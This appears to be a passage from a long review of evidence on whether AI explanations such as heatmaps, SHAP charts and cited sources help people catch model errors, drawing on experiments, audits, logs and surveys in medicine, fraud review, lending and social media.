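The physicians looked at the screen much more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one place) compared with 704. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not significant. The physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but these ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at the explanations. Staff could therefore tell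 an operator that explanatory charts are useful even if they barely read them.

The study's size and design weaken the null result as evidence. Nagendran and colleagues calculate that they had too few participants to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. They also showed the same explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A physician could not have learned from the list of important features alone that the dose was wrong, so ignoring the list may have been sensible.

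AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a much more favourable result. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, led a study in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI's rating of how suspicious the images were, and finally with the rating and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers secretly moved 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw an altered rating before making their own, they went along with it in 36.1 per cent of cases without the heatmap and 17.8 per cent with it. When they rated the images first and then saw an altered rating, they wrongly changed their minds in 33.9 per cent of cases without the heatmap and 17.2 per cent with it.

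This experiment leaves it uncertain whether heatmaps would halve over-reliance in real use. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the third round, after reading the same examinations twice and gaining more experience of the AI, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The errors were also artificial. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered model, they may have conflicted with the altered ratings and revealed the errors. A model that makes a real mistake produces both the wrong rating and the heatmap, so the two may agree. Half of the examinations showed cancer, far more than in screening. The researchers present the results as a demonstration that the bias can be changed and don't claim to know how common it is in clinics.

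### Heatmaps in a factory and on chest X-rays

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from two preregistered experiments, for which the researchers published their hypotheses in advance. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, randomly assigned people to see either a score from 0 to 100 or the same score with a heatmap. In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Both groups were doing work they knew, with real images:

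| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.01 | 4.88 | 10.71 | 10.29 |

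Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty images people reject and the share of sound ones they accept. It improved significantly in both experiments, and people did not take longer to decide. Nearly three quarters of the factory workers with heatmaps did better than the model did alone. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task online with people who had no experience of it, the heatmaps still improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points.

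With heatmaps, the factory workers overruled more of the model's wrong predictions and the radiologists overruled fewer, so the two experiments disagree on the question that matters most for an explanation guard. Both results rest on very few images, because the model's accuracy in each experiment implies that it made only five errors: two missed defects or lesions and three false alarms. On average, each factory worker with heatmaps judged about half an image more correctly among the wrong predictions and about ten more among the right ones. Each radiologist judged about a third of an image fewer correctly among the wrong predictions and about four more among the right ones. In both experiments, the heatmaps helped mainly because people who saw only a score had rejected too many right predictions.

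With heatmaps, the radiologists raised fewer false alarms but found the same share of lesions. Fewer false alarms are a real benefit, since a radiologist who rejects a correct "no lesion" prediction may send a healthy patient for a CT scan. But this result is not evidence that heatmaps help doctors catch the model's mistakes.

The factory heatmaps were also an unusual kind of explanation because they showed the worker the suspected location of the defect, by marking places where a board differed from a faultless one. This location was new information for the worker, much like a second, more detailed prediction. Senoner and colleagues say that the heatmap adds no information on the model's side, because the score is the same. Bars that rank income and arrears give the loan officer nothing comparable, since both facts are already on the form.

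Senoner and colleagues suggest why explanations had helped less in earlier work. In the trial with 457 clinicians, explanations added only 1.5 points to accuracy with the standard model. The same clinicians also saw a biased model, which may have reduced their trust. This is plausible, but it implies that explanations may also help less in deployment, because anyone who works with a model for months will see it make mistakes.

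### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

Two studies of the same fraud analysts appear to reach opposite conclusions. An online retailer used a random forest to score purchases for the risk of fraud, and three professional analysts reviewed the uncertain ones. Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave them the transaction data alone, then added the model's score, and then added the six features that mattered most according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for trees. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts on new transactions, in conditions closer to their daily work. They made these changes:

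- Fraud made up 15 per cent of the cases, as it did in practice, instead of 50 per cent.
- The analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague as well as approving or declining it.
- Each condition had 500 transactions instead of 200 or 300.
- Two new conditions had fake explanations, made of randomly chosen features or of irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an IP address.
- The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions.

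| The analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, repeat | Seconds, repeat | Revenue lost, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
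| With random features | | | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 experiment, explanations seemed to recover much of the accuracy that analysts had lost when they saw the score. In the repeat, explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, lost revenue or the share of cases that analysts passed on, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones. Analysts took about 15 seconds longer per case with SHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone.

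Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the reversal to the more realistic design, and the share of fraud explains part of it. If the analysts had kept their 2021 error rates but only 15 per cent of the cases had been fraudulent, they would have been right in about 77 per cent of cases with the data alone, 72 per cent with the score and between 78 and 81 per cent with explanations. The data alone would no longer have come first, because avoiding false alarms matters more when fraud is rare. But the explanations would still have looked better than the score by at least six points.

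That advantage disappeared for another reason, and the simplest reading is that much of it was luck. Jesus and colleagues reported in 2021 that it was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant. The 2021 figure for the score alone came from 200 transactions, on which the analysts were right about half the time and agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. With 500 new transactions, the score alone did as well as the explanations. The new revenue measure cannot be the cause, because the advantage disappeared in ordinary accuracy too. Still, the changes all happened together, so their effects cannot be completely separated.

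The revenue measure matters for a different comparison. Let $B$ be the value of the legitimate purchases that the analysts blocked, $M$ the value of the frauds they missed and $L$ the value of all legitimate purchases. With the costs that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, the share of revenue lost is

$$\frac{0.8\,B+3\,M}{4\,L}.$$

Blocking a legitimate purchase of $100 costs $80, since the customer may pay another way or never return. Missing a fraud of $100 costs $300, because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the card's owner and may attract more fraud. The 4 in the denominator includes the customer's expected future purchases. The score raised accuracy by nearly six points but hardly helped by this measure, because the analysts missed about as much fraud as before. Accuracy and losses were both highest with LIME. An experiment that counted only right and wrong decisions might have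 led the retailer to choose LIME.

With real explanations, the analysts said they were sure of their decisions more than ten percentage points more often than with the score alone. They noticed that the fake explanations were poor and rated the information much lower, but their decisions were no worse with them. Three people went through the conditions in a fixed order. SHAP was the first explanation they saw and the fake ones were the last, so they may have spent some of the extra seconds they took with SHAP learning to read the lists.

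### Differences between people and between tasks

Explanations can have opposite effects on different people, which an average doesn't show. In Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues' (2025) *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The model they used compared parts of each image with parts of its training images, and the explanation displayed those comparisons. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with an explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant, and some people's estimates got worse. One participant agreed with the model in 49 per cent of cases before seeing explanations and 98 per cent afterwards, while another went from 97 to 69 per cent.

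Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from explanations. The only predictor was participants' opinion of the explanations after using them, and those who found them helpful tended to be the ones whose errors had fallen. This conflicts with the eye-tracking study, in which ratings were unrelated to attention. Both studies are small and measured different things, so an operator has little basis for trusting or dismissing staff ratings in general. Measuring each person's decisions with and without explanations would be safer.

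Nicolson and colleagues also define appropriate reliance for numerical estimates, where nobody is exactly right, as following the model when its estimate is better than one's own and ignoring it when it is worse. By that standard, 65.8 per cent of the estimates were appropriate without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them, again not a significant change. With explanations, people ignored the model when it was better about twice as often as they followed it when it was worse. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it every time. Their reluctance is more surprising because they had not trained to estimate age by eye.

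The effect of explanations also depends on the task. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 studies of heatmaps and found that they can improve performance but quite often have no effect or even reduce it. Müller separates tasks about the AI, such as judging whether it is right, from tasks about the image, such as deciding what it shows. Heatmaps helped more often in tasks about the AI, though usually only when the prediction was wrong. In tasks about the image, they usually helped only when the prediction was right.

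A developer who inspects a model is evaluating the AI, and heatmaps can help find its errors. Operators, such as a radiologist with a patient or a loan officer with an application, are judging a case, and for them explanations tend to help when the model is already right. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, but the factory workers do not. The journal version of the review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), adds that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the explanation method had surprisingly little effect. A hospital that replaces Grad-CAM with a newer method should therefore not expect the switch alone to change its doctors' decisions much.

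Expertise has no consistent effect either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that internal medicine and emergency physicians read chest X-rays significantly better with annotated advice, while radiologists improved only slightly. In the Siemens task, however, experienced workers gained slightly more than novices. The wider literature rarely tests experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by people's behaviour, and 20 of them used novices. Across the remedies these studies tested, including explanations, they counted seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative effects and six with no clear effect.

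### Answers with reasons, sources and contradictions

Language models usually give reasons without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these reasons affect people answering difficult factual questions. They use "explanation" to mean details that support the answer, whether or not those details faithfully describe how the model produced it. They first asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. The participants treated contradictions as warning signs and looked for sources to verify details.

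In the main experiment, 308 people saw answers from a fictional model called Theta. Kim and colleagues had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity so that they could vary whether each answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations and sources each made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

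People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained contradictions than when it was consistent or there was none. An explanation with contradictions can therefore protect readers better than a polished one. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory, and the contradictions had arisen naturally, so something else about those three questions could have made people suspicious. This protection is also unreliable, because a model that improves at writing may remove the contradictions without making its answers more accurate.

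### The cost of checking

The leading account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when it makes checking the answer cheaper. People have limited time, and checking takes effort. A simple version of the account is that a person checks a prediction when

$$p\,b>c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong, as the person sees it, $b$ is the benefit of catching an error, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose catching an error is worth 30 minutes of a loan officer's time, and the officer thinks that one prediction in ten is wrong. A check is then worth up to three minutes. If reading the whole file takes ten minutes, the officer will accept the score. An explanation that reduces the check to one minute, for instance by linking to the exact entry for the missed payments, makes it worthwhile.

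But an explanation can also change $p$. If the officer sees a chart and comes to believe that only one prediction in a hundred is wrong, a check is worth only 18 seconds, and the officer will skip even a one-minute check. Whether over-reliance falls or rises depends on which effect is larger. An explanation that reassures people without making the answer easier to check can only increase over-reliance.

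The account fits the factory experiment very well. The workers had a reference picture of a faultless board, and the heatmap showed them where to look. Comparing one spot on two pictures is quick and usually conclusive, so they could confirm a correct alarm or dismiss a false one within their usual five seconds. The account also fits the language-model experiment. A link reduces the work of checking a fact, and a contradiction exposes a problem without further work. A fluent and consistent explanation does neither but still raises confidence. Sources may also have had part of their effect without being opened, since Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on them.

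For the fraud analysts, the most important features were mostly facts they could already see, and they could not tell from a list of six whether the customer was genuine. Reading the list took extra time and did not make the answer easier to check. Phoning the customer would have settled many cases, but it took as much effort as before. The analysts asked for an interface that used the explanations to direct them to the relevant information and save time, which is the kind of change the account recommends.

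The results for the radiologists and the 457 clinicians are harder to fit to this account. A heatmap shows where to look on an X-ray, which makes searching easier, but the difficult part is often judging whether a shadow is a lesion. The radiologists found it easier to accept correct predictions but no easier to reject wrong ones, as one would expect if the heatmap helped with searching but not with judging. Yet radiologists in the mammography study had similar help and were misled by only half as many wrong ratings. The account may still hold if the altered ratings were easy to catch because they conflicted with the heatmaps, but that is an explanation after the fact.

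The account's main weakness is that almost none of these experiments measured the effort of checking, so it is too easy to see a benefit and infer that checking must have taken little effort. Time per decision is a poor substitute because people who check faster may also check more often, which can leave the total time unchanged. The account also does not predict why one sonographer came to agree with the model almost completely while another moved away from it. Kim and colleagues come closest to a proper test, because they added or removed sources for the same answers. A better test would keep the explanation the same and vary only the work needed to check it, for example by giving half of the loan officers a direct link to the credit-bureau entry and making the others request it.

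Even so, the account is the best practical guide available. It suggests that the lender should worry less about which attribution method to buy and more about what the officer can do with the result. The officer would find it hard to check "Arrears: 0.375", but could check "Two missed payments in March on a card opened in Leeds" in seconds with an applicant who has never lived there.

### Three measures of an explanation's value

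Explanations may make no difference in an experiment because they contain nothing useful, because people already know what they contain, or because people fail to use them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman distinguish these possibilities by measuring the most anyone could gain from the explanations, how much of that gain people's own judgement does not already provide, and how much people gain in practice.

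Suppose the lender's model recommends refusing 100 applicants, and 80 of the refusals are right. The explanation lists postcode first in 15 cases, and 12 of those refusals are wrong. Someone who refused everybody would make 80 right decisions. Someone who approved those 15 applicants and refused the rest would be right about 12 of the 15 and 77 of the other 85, or 89 in total. The first measure is therefore nine decisions.

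Now suppose that an experienced officer, reading the files without explanations, overrules eight of those 12 wrong refusals and none of the right ones. The officer makes 88 right decisions. The explanation points to seven further cases, and approving them would correct four wrong refusals but spoil three right ones. The best possible use of the officer's judgement and the explanation together therefore gives 89 right decisions, so the second measure is one decision. If officers who see the explanations in an experiment make only 86 right decisions, perhaps because a tidy chart makes them doubt the model less, the third measure is −2.

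The experiments described above all estimate only the third measure. When real and random features led to the same losses from fraud, SHAP's lists may have contained nothing useful, or the analysts may not have known how to use them. Training might help with the second problem but not with the first. The lender can investigate without recruiting anyone, by using past cases with known outcomes to train a second model that predicts from the score and the explanation when the first model was wrong. If the explanation does not improve those predictions, there may be little in it for an officer to find. If it does, the lender can add the officers' past decisions to see how much of the improvement remains before paying for an experiment.

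## Logs, audits and interviews on deployed explanations

In an experiment, researchers show people the explanation, but in ordinary work a loan officer with forty files to clear can leave the explanation panel closed, and an applicant can throw the letter away after reading the first line. Logs and audits record what people and systems did after explanations were deployed. Interviews and surveys collect what people say they did or think they would do, and usually give a more favourable picture than logs and audits.

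### How often people open explanations

Readers can check an AI search summary by clicking one of the links in it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 American adults who agreed to share their browsing. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these produced an AI summary. Most summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1 per cent of their visits to pages with a summary, and ended their browsing session on the page in 26 per cent.

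The true rate may be somewhat higher. Pew matched the next page each person visited against only the first three sources in the summary, so it missed clicks on a fourth source. It also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, and some links may have changed by then. But the true rate would have to be many times higher for most readers to have been checking their answers. Many searches are too trivial to be worth checking, so the other 99 per cent were not necessarily careless.

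Pew also found that people clicked on ordinary search results in 8 per cent of visits with a summary and 15 per cent of those without one. This is weaker evidence that summaries discourage clicking, because the two groups of searches differed. Google produced a summary for 53 per cent of searches with ten words or more but only 8 per cent of those with one or two.

Hospital software also logs what its users open. The CONCERN early warning system uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to predict whether a patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. It shows a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list, and double-clicking the icon opens a screen with details of the prediction. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to use the system or continue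 usual care. Over 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 35.6 per cent lower with the system (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 47).

This is an impressive result for the system as a whole, but the trial didn't test the details screen separately. It compared units with both the icon and the screen to units with neither, so the colours alone may have produced the whole benefit. To find out, the hospitals would need a third group of units with an icon that doesn't open.

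*Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) used the trial's log files to count how often clinicians opened the details screen. The counts did not differ significantly by the patient's sex, race, ethnicity or primary language. This is reassuring about equal treatment, but use could still be low for every group. Counting openings also misses use of the system by nurses who see a red icon and go straight to the bedside, which may be the best possible response.

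Some counters record even less. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (2020) reports that over three weeks a hospital's software displayed the model's scores in 1,122 patient lists, and clinicians opened 3,374 reports on single patients. The first count went up whenever a list appeared, whether or not anyone looked at the score column. Clinicians opened fewer single-patient reports as the period went on, perhaps because the hospital had fewer COVID-19 patients. Similarly, if a lender's officers opened 500 explanations last month and 300 this month, the lender cannot interpret the fall without knowing how many files they handled each month.

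The operator can also limit how often users open explanations. *Facebook blocks users from checking how multiple adverts target them*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, describes how researchers there opened "Why am I seeing this ad?" on two or three posts a minute. Facebook temporarily blocked them after about five minutes. A low count of openings can therefore partly reflect the platform's restrictions.

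Records that connect explanations to decisions are rarer than records of clicks. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis patients in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, most often SHAP. Few of these studies linked the explanations to clinicians' behaviour or to use in a working hospital. Comparable public records from lenders appear to be even rarer.

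### Checking the stated reason from outside

Explanations might be false even if everybody read them. Outsiders can sometimes show that one is false without access to the model, by comparing what it says about a person's behaviour with what the person did.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested TikTok's explanations of why it recommends a video. They used *sockpuppets*, automated accounts whose every action the researchers control, and compared the stated reasons with the accounts' behaviour and information about the videos. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything.

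That explanation is wrong about the input, so an auditor can reject it without knowing how the recommendation model works. The test is much weaker at showing that an explanation is right. If an account has commented on cooking videos and gets the same explanation with a new cooking video, the statement is true, but the comments may not have influenced the recommendation. Mousavi and colleagues also found that some generic reasons were always present, such as "This video is popular in your country". Such a reason can be true for every viewer in the country and still explain very little about why one of them got the video.

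A lender could run the same audit on itself at almost no cost by submitting invented applications with no arrears and counting the refusal letters that mention arrears. Any such letter would reveal a fault in the software, whatever the model had done.

Audit results can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sockpuppet studies of what personalises the feed and found that the results had changed significantly in three years. Repeating the studies took about nine person-months over five months. They examined recommendations rather than explanations, but the 34 per cent figure may also be out of date, because it describes TikTok as it was before May 2024.

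In early 2024, Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, studied whether Facebook's explanations help people control the advertisements they see. They recruited 201 users and, for each of two topics, parenting and body weight control, randomly chose about half of the participants to mark it "See less"; 74 did so. Participants shared their advertisements and the attached explanations in three rounds about a week apart. The control did not significantly reduce advertisements on either topic, and the explanations did not show why those advertisements kept appearing. Most explanations for plainly local advertisements did not mention any specific local targeting.

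Castleman and Korolova suggest that the explanations were built for an older system. Advertisers used to choose categories such as "interested in parenting", and Facebook could repeat the category to the user. With newer tools, an advertiser can let Meta's AI choose the audience, so there may be no category to repeat. This is plausible, but the study did not directly compare advertisements targeted in these two ways.

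Their result on the "See less" control also needs some caution. Only 74 people used it, so the study could have missed a modest reduction. The researchers also sent 141 of the 201 participants to advertisers' websites because those participants had seen no advertisements on their topic. Such visits can prompt further advertisements. This made the test demanding but still fair, because Facebook had promised fewer advertisements on the topic however people browsed.

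*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026), a later audit covering more platforms, analysed 48,511 "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, collected through a browser extension from users in Germany. Facebook and Instagram gave fairly consistent and detailed reasons. YouTube's were mostly generic, and X sometimes said the reason was unavailable. In controlled experiments on YouTube, the notices never showed some of the targeting criteria.

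Benzaamia and colleagues also compared the notices with the public databases in which the platforms list their advertisements. Of the targeting details that users saw, 46.5 per cent were missing from Google's database and 28.9 per cent from X's. The databases listed every targeting choice as the advertiser's, although the experiments showed that the platforms' own systems had added some of them. Comparing two accounts of the same decision can expose an error even when nobody outside the company knows the true reason, but two accounts that agree may share the same mistake.

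### Explanations in the hands of engineers

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known interviews on deployed explanations, though they are now old. The interviews covered about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Most of the explanations in use helped engineers debug the models they had built, and they seldom reached the people affected by the predictions.

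Explanations can help debug more than the model. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (2024) trained models on a hospital's alert logs to predict when staff would ignore an alert, then used explanation methods to turn the predictions into simple rules. One rule was that staff were less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert for a patient in hospice care. The obvious remedy was to stop sending that alert for such patients. The developers had time to check each suggestion against the history of changes to the alerts and to interview staff about it, but a nurse who receives one alert during a shift has neither the time nor the logs to do this.

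Data scientists can misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use standard tools, including SHAP, on a dataset with planted faults, and surveyed 197 others. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many took the charts at face value, and some accepted explanations that the researchers had altered so that they no longer made sense. The participants build models for a living, so a loan officer with no training is unlikely to read the same charts any better.

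A recent survey suggests that checking is still haphazard. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. The answers most relevant to an operator were:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations helped significantly | 44.1% | 15 |
| Explanations helped moderately | 32.4% | 11 |
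| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% | 15 |
| Found it hard to explain the results to end users | 44.1% | 15 |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
| Used quantitative measures | 35.3% | 12 |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% | 8 |
| Ran a study with users | 11.8% | 4 |

Of the 34 participants, 26 found explanations at least moderately helpful and 15 did not know how to check them, so at least seven were in both groups. The explanations may have helped these people, for example by suggesting a fault that they then confirmed in the data. But they could not have known whether the explanations described the model correctly.

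The most common way to check an explanation is to compare it with expert knowledge. This is a poor check because it measures plausibility (whether the explanation makes sense to the expert) rather than faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model made its prediction). If a credit model relies on postcodes and the explanation correctly lists them, a lending expert may conclude that the explanation method is broken.

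The percentages are imprecise. Even if the 34 had been a random sample, the true share of practitioners who skip checking faithfulness or assume it could be from about 12 to 40 per cent. They were also volunteers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who like explanations may have been more willing to take part. They add, citing Kaur and colleagues, that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. The admission by 15 people that they did not know how to check quality is therefore more convincing than the figure for helpfulness, since people have little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance.

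Lack of training is only part of the difficulty. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that accepted tests can give conflicting results on whether the same explanation is faithful, so developers and auditors have to choose between them. The explanations themselves also conflict, and the practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* had no principled way to settle such conflicts. Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents mostly chose a method because it was easy to implement (52.9 per cent) or popular (47.1 per cent). Only 29.4 per cent mentioned rigorous research behind it.

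### Clinicians and explained alerts

Clinicians seem less troubled by such conflicts than developers. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. They showed the clinicians a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's condition sets off the hospital's existing alarm. Each warning came with two lists of three factors, produced by different explanation methods. For one patient, the vital sign that later triggered the alarm was at the top of one list and missing from the other.

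The participants were largely unconcerned, as long as the warning was accurate. Six said they cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations. Twelve would take the explained warning as a prompt to review the patient and weigh it with everything else they knew. This is sensible in intensive care, where the clinician can examine the patient whichever list is right. A loan officer cannot examine an applicant in the same way. If one list points to arrears and the other to income, the officer may have only the file to decide between them.

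However, Rahman and colleagues chose only cases in which the prediction was correct, because they wanted to know whether a poor explanation would make clinicians reject a good warning. It seems that it would not, but the study can't show whether conflicting explanations would help clinicians notice a bad warning. None of the 14 had worked with an AI-based decision tool, so they were describing what they expected to do. Eleven had used simpler, rule-based tools and three still charted on paper.

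Twelve participants trusted the tool more when its explanation matched their own thinking. One neonatal doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study of staff who treat heart disease, participants strongly supported SHAP charts. One liked that the top factor "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another said they did not know what a SHAP value is, and several found the axis labels unclear until someone explained them.

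An explanation that matches expectations can be a good sign when the clinician has formed an opinion first and the explanation is faithful. But clinicians who look for a match will least welcome the explanations that might be most informative, those showing that the model is relying on something odd. Four of Rahman and colleagues' participants said that a plausible explanation could challenge their view as well as confirm it, and one senior doctor would then think again.

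Participants also expected to need explanations less as they gained experience with a tool. This is a serious problem for an operator that relies on explanations as a safeguard, because the model may develop a fault years later, after staff have stopped reading them.

### Why reported usefulness and recorded use diverge

Much of the difference between the survey and log findings comes from comparing different people. About three quarters of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents found explanations helpful, while Pew's readers opened a source once in a hundred visits. A developer who spends a week with a model has a reason to study its explanations and the skill to follow up on them, while someone looking up a recipe has neither. Both findings can be true, but we can't use either to predict what a loan officer will do with an explanation.

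People may also call an explanation "helpful" because it changed a decision, saved time, or only made them feel better about a decision they would have made anyway. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), clinicians valued attributions, counterfactuals and rules alike, and all three increased their trust in the model. More trust is useful only if the model is reliable enough to justify it, and asking people how much they trust a model cannot determine that.

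Ratings can fail to distinguish good explanations from empty ones. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared people who practised a task with an AI agent that gave no explanations, *placebic* ones (which look like explanations but contain no useful information) or ones they could act on. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the agent or in their ratings of how well it explained itself. With only 29 to 35 people in each group, a small difference could have gone undetected. Still, a lender that relied on a satisfaction survey could easily fail to tell useful explanations from empty ones.

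The best way to find out whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour is to measure both in the same people. The eye-tracking study of intensive-care physicians and the repeated experiment with fraud analysts both did this, and the questionnaire answers would not have predicted behaviour in either study.

Low use can also be misleading. Suppose the lender's model refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and officers open the explanation for 100. If they choose files at random, they will see explanations for about five of the wrong refusals, but if they choose files that look doubtful, they may see 30. The opening rate is 10 per cent in both cases, even though the second approach leads officers to six times as many mistakes.

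### How an operator could measure use

An operator can start by logging each time someone opens an explanation, along with the case, the model's output and the final decision. The log should also include every case in which an explanation was available but nobody opened it, because the operator needs both counts to calculate how often explanations are opened. If the explanation is always visible, there are no openings to count, and the operator would have to hide the details behind a click or measure something else.

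Logs can easily record how long someone spends on an explanation, but that time is hard to interpret. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), two clinicians who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 seconds on each explanation from AraucanaXAI, which fits a small decision tree near the case. The longer time could mean that the tree contained more of interest or that it was harder to read. In a log, it could also mean that the clinician had stopped to do something else. Very short times are more informative, because one second is too short to compare ten features with a file.

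Overrides are a better measure if the operator separates overrides of wrong outputs from overrides of right ones. If all overrides were counted together, an officer who rejected the model's outputs at random would score well. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* (2026) recommends that evaluations of interactive explanations include whether people detect failures, how much they rely on the system, and when they override it.

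Even then, comparing cases in which officers opened the explanation with cases in which they didn't can mislead badly. Officers are likely to open it when a file already looks strange. The lender can avoid this problem by making the explanation unavailable for a randomly chosen half of the cases. Suppose the results are:

| | Explanation available | Explanation unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
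| Wrong refusals among them | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong refusals overruled | 22 | 20 |
| Right refusals overruled | 40 | 38 |

Suppose also that, where the explanation was available, officers opened it for 20 of the 50 wrong refusals and overruled 15 of those (75 per cent). They overruled seven of the 30 where they did not open it (23 per cent). The gap between these rates overstates the explanation's effect, because officers overruled 22 of the 50 in total, compared with 20 of 50 when it was unavailable. At best, the explanation led them to correct two more wrong refusals, and they also overturned two more right ones.

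A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance. The lender would need about 385 wrong refusals in each group to have an 80 per cent probability of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent in the share overruled, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If one refusal in twenty is wrong, each group would need about 7,700 refusals. A large lender could collect these in a few weeks or months, but a small hospital department might need years to collect as many decisions.

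The lender also has to know which refusals were wrong, but it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Experienced officers could review a random sample of refusals without seeing the score, though they may share the model's mistakes. The lender could instead plant test files that contain known errors, such as a stranger's arrears, and count how many the officers catch. It decides how many files to plant, so it can also make sure there are enough cases. The files must not affect real applicants, and their errors must resemble real ones closely enough that officers do not learn to spot the test.

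Surveys are still worth doing if the operator can link them to the logs. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, a trial protocol, describes plans to collect usage data and ask clinicians how understandable, competent and trustworthy they found the system. If the officers who praise the lender's explanations are also the ones who catch more planted errors with them than without, their praise is informative. If they catch no more, the lender should ask what they like about the explanations before spending more on them.

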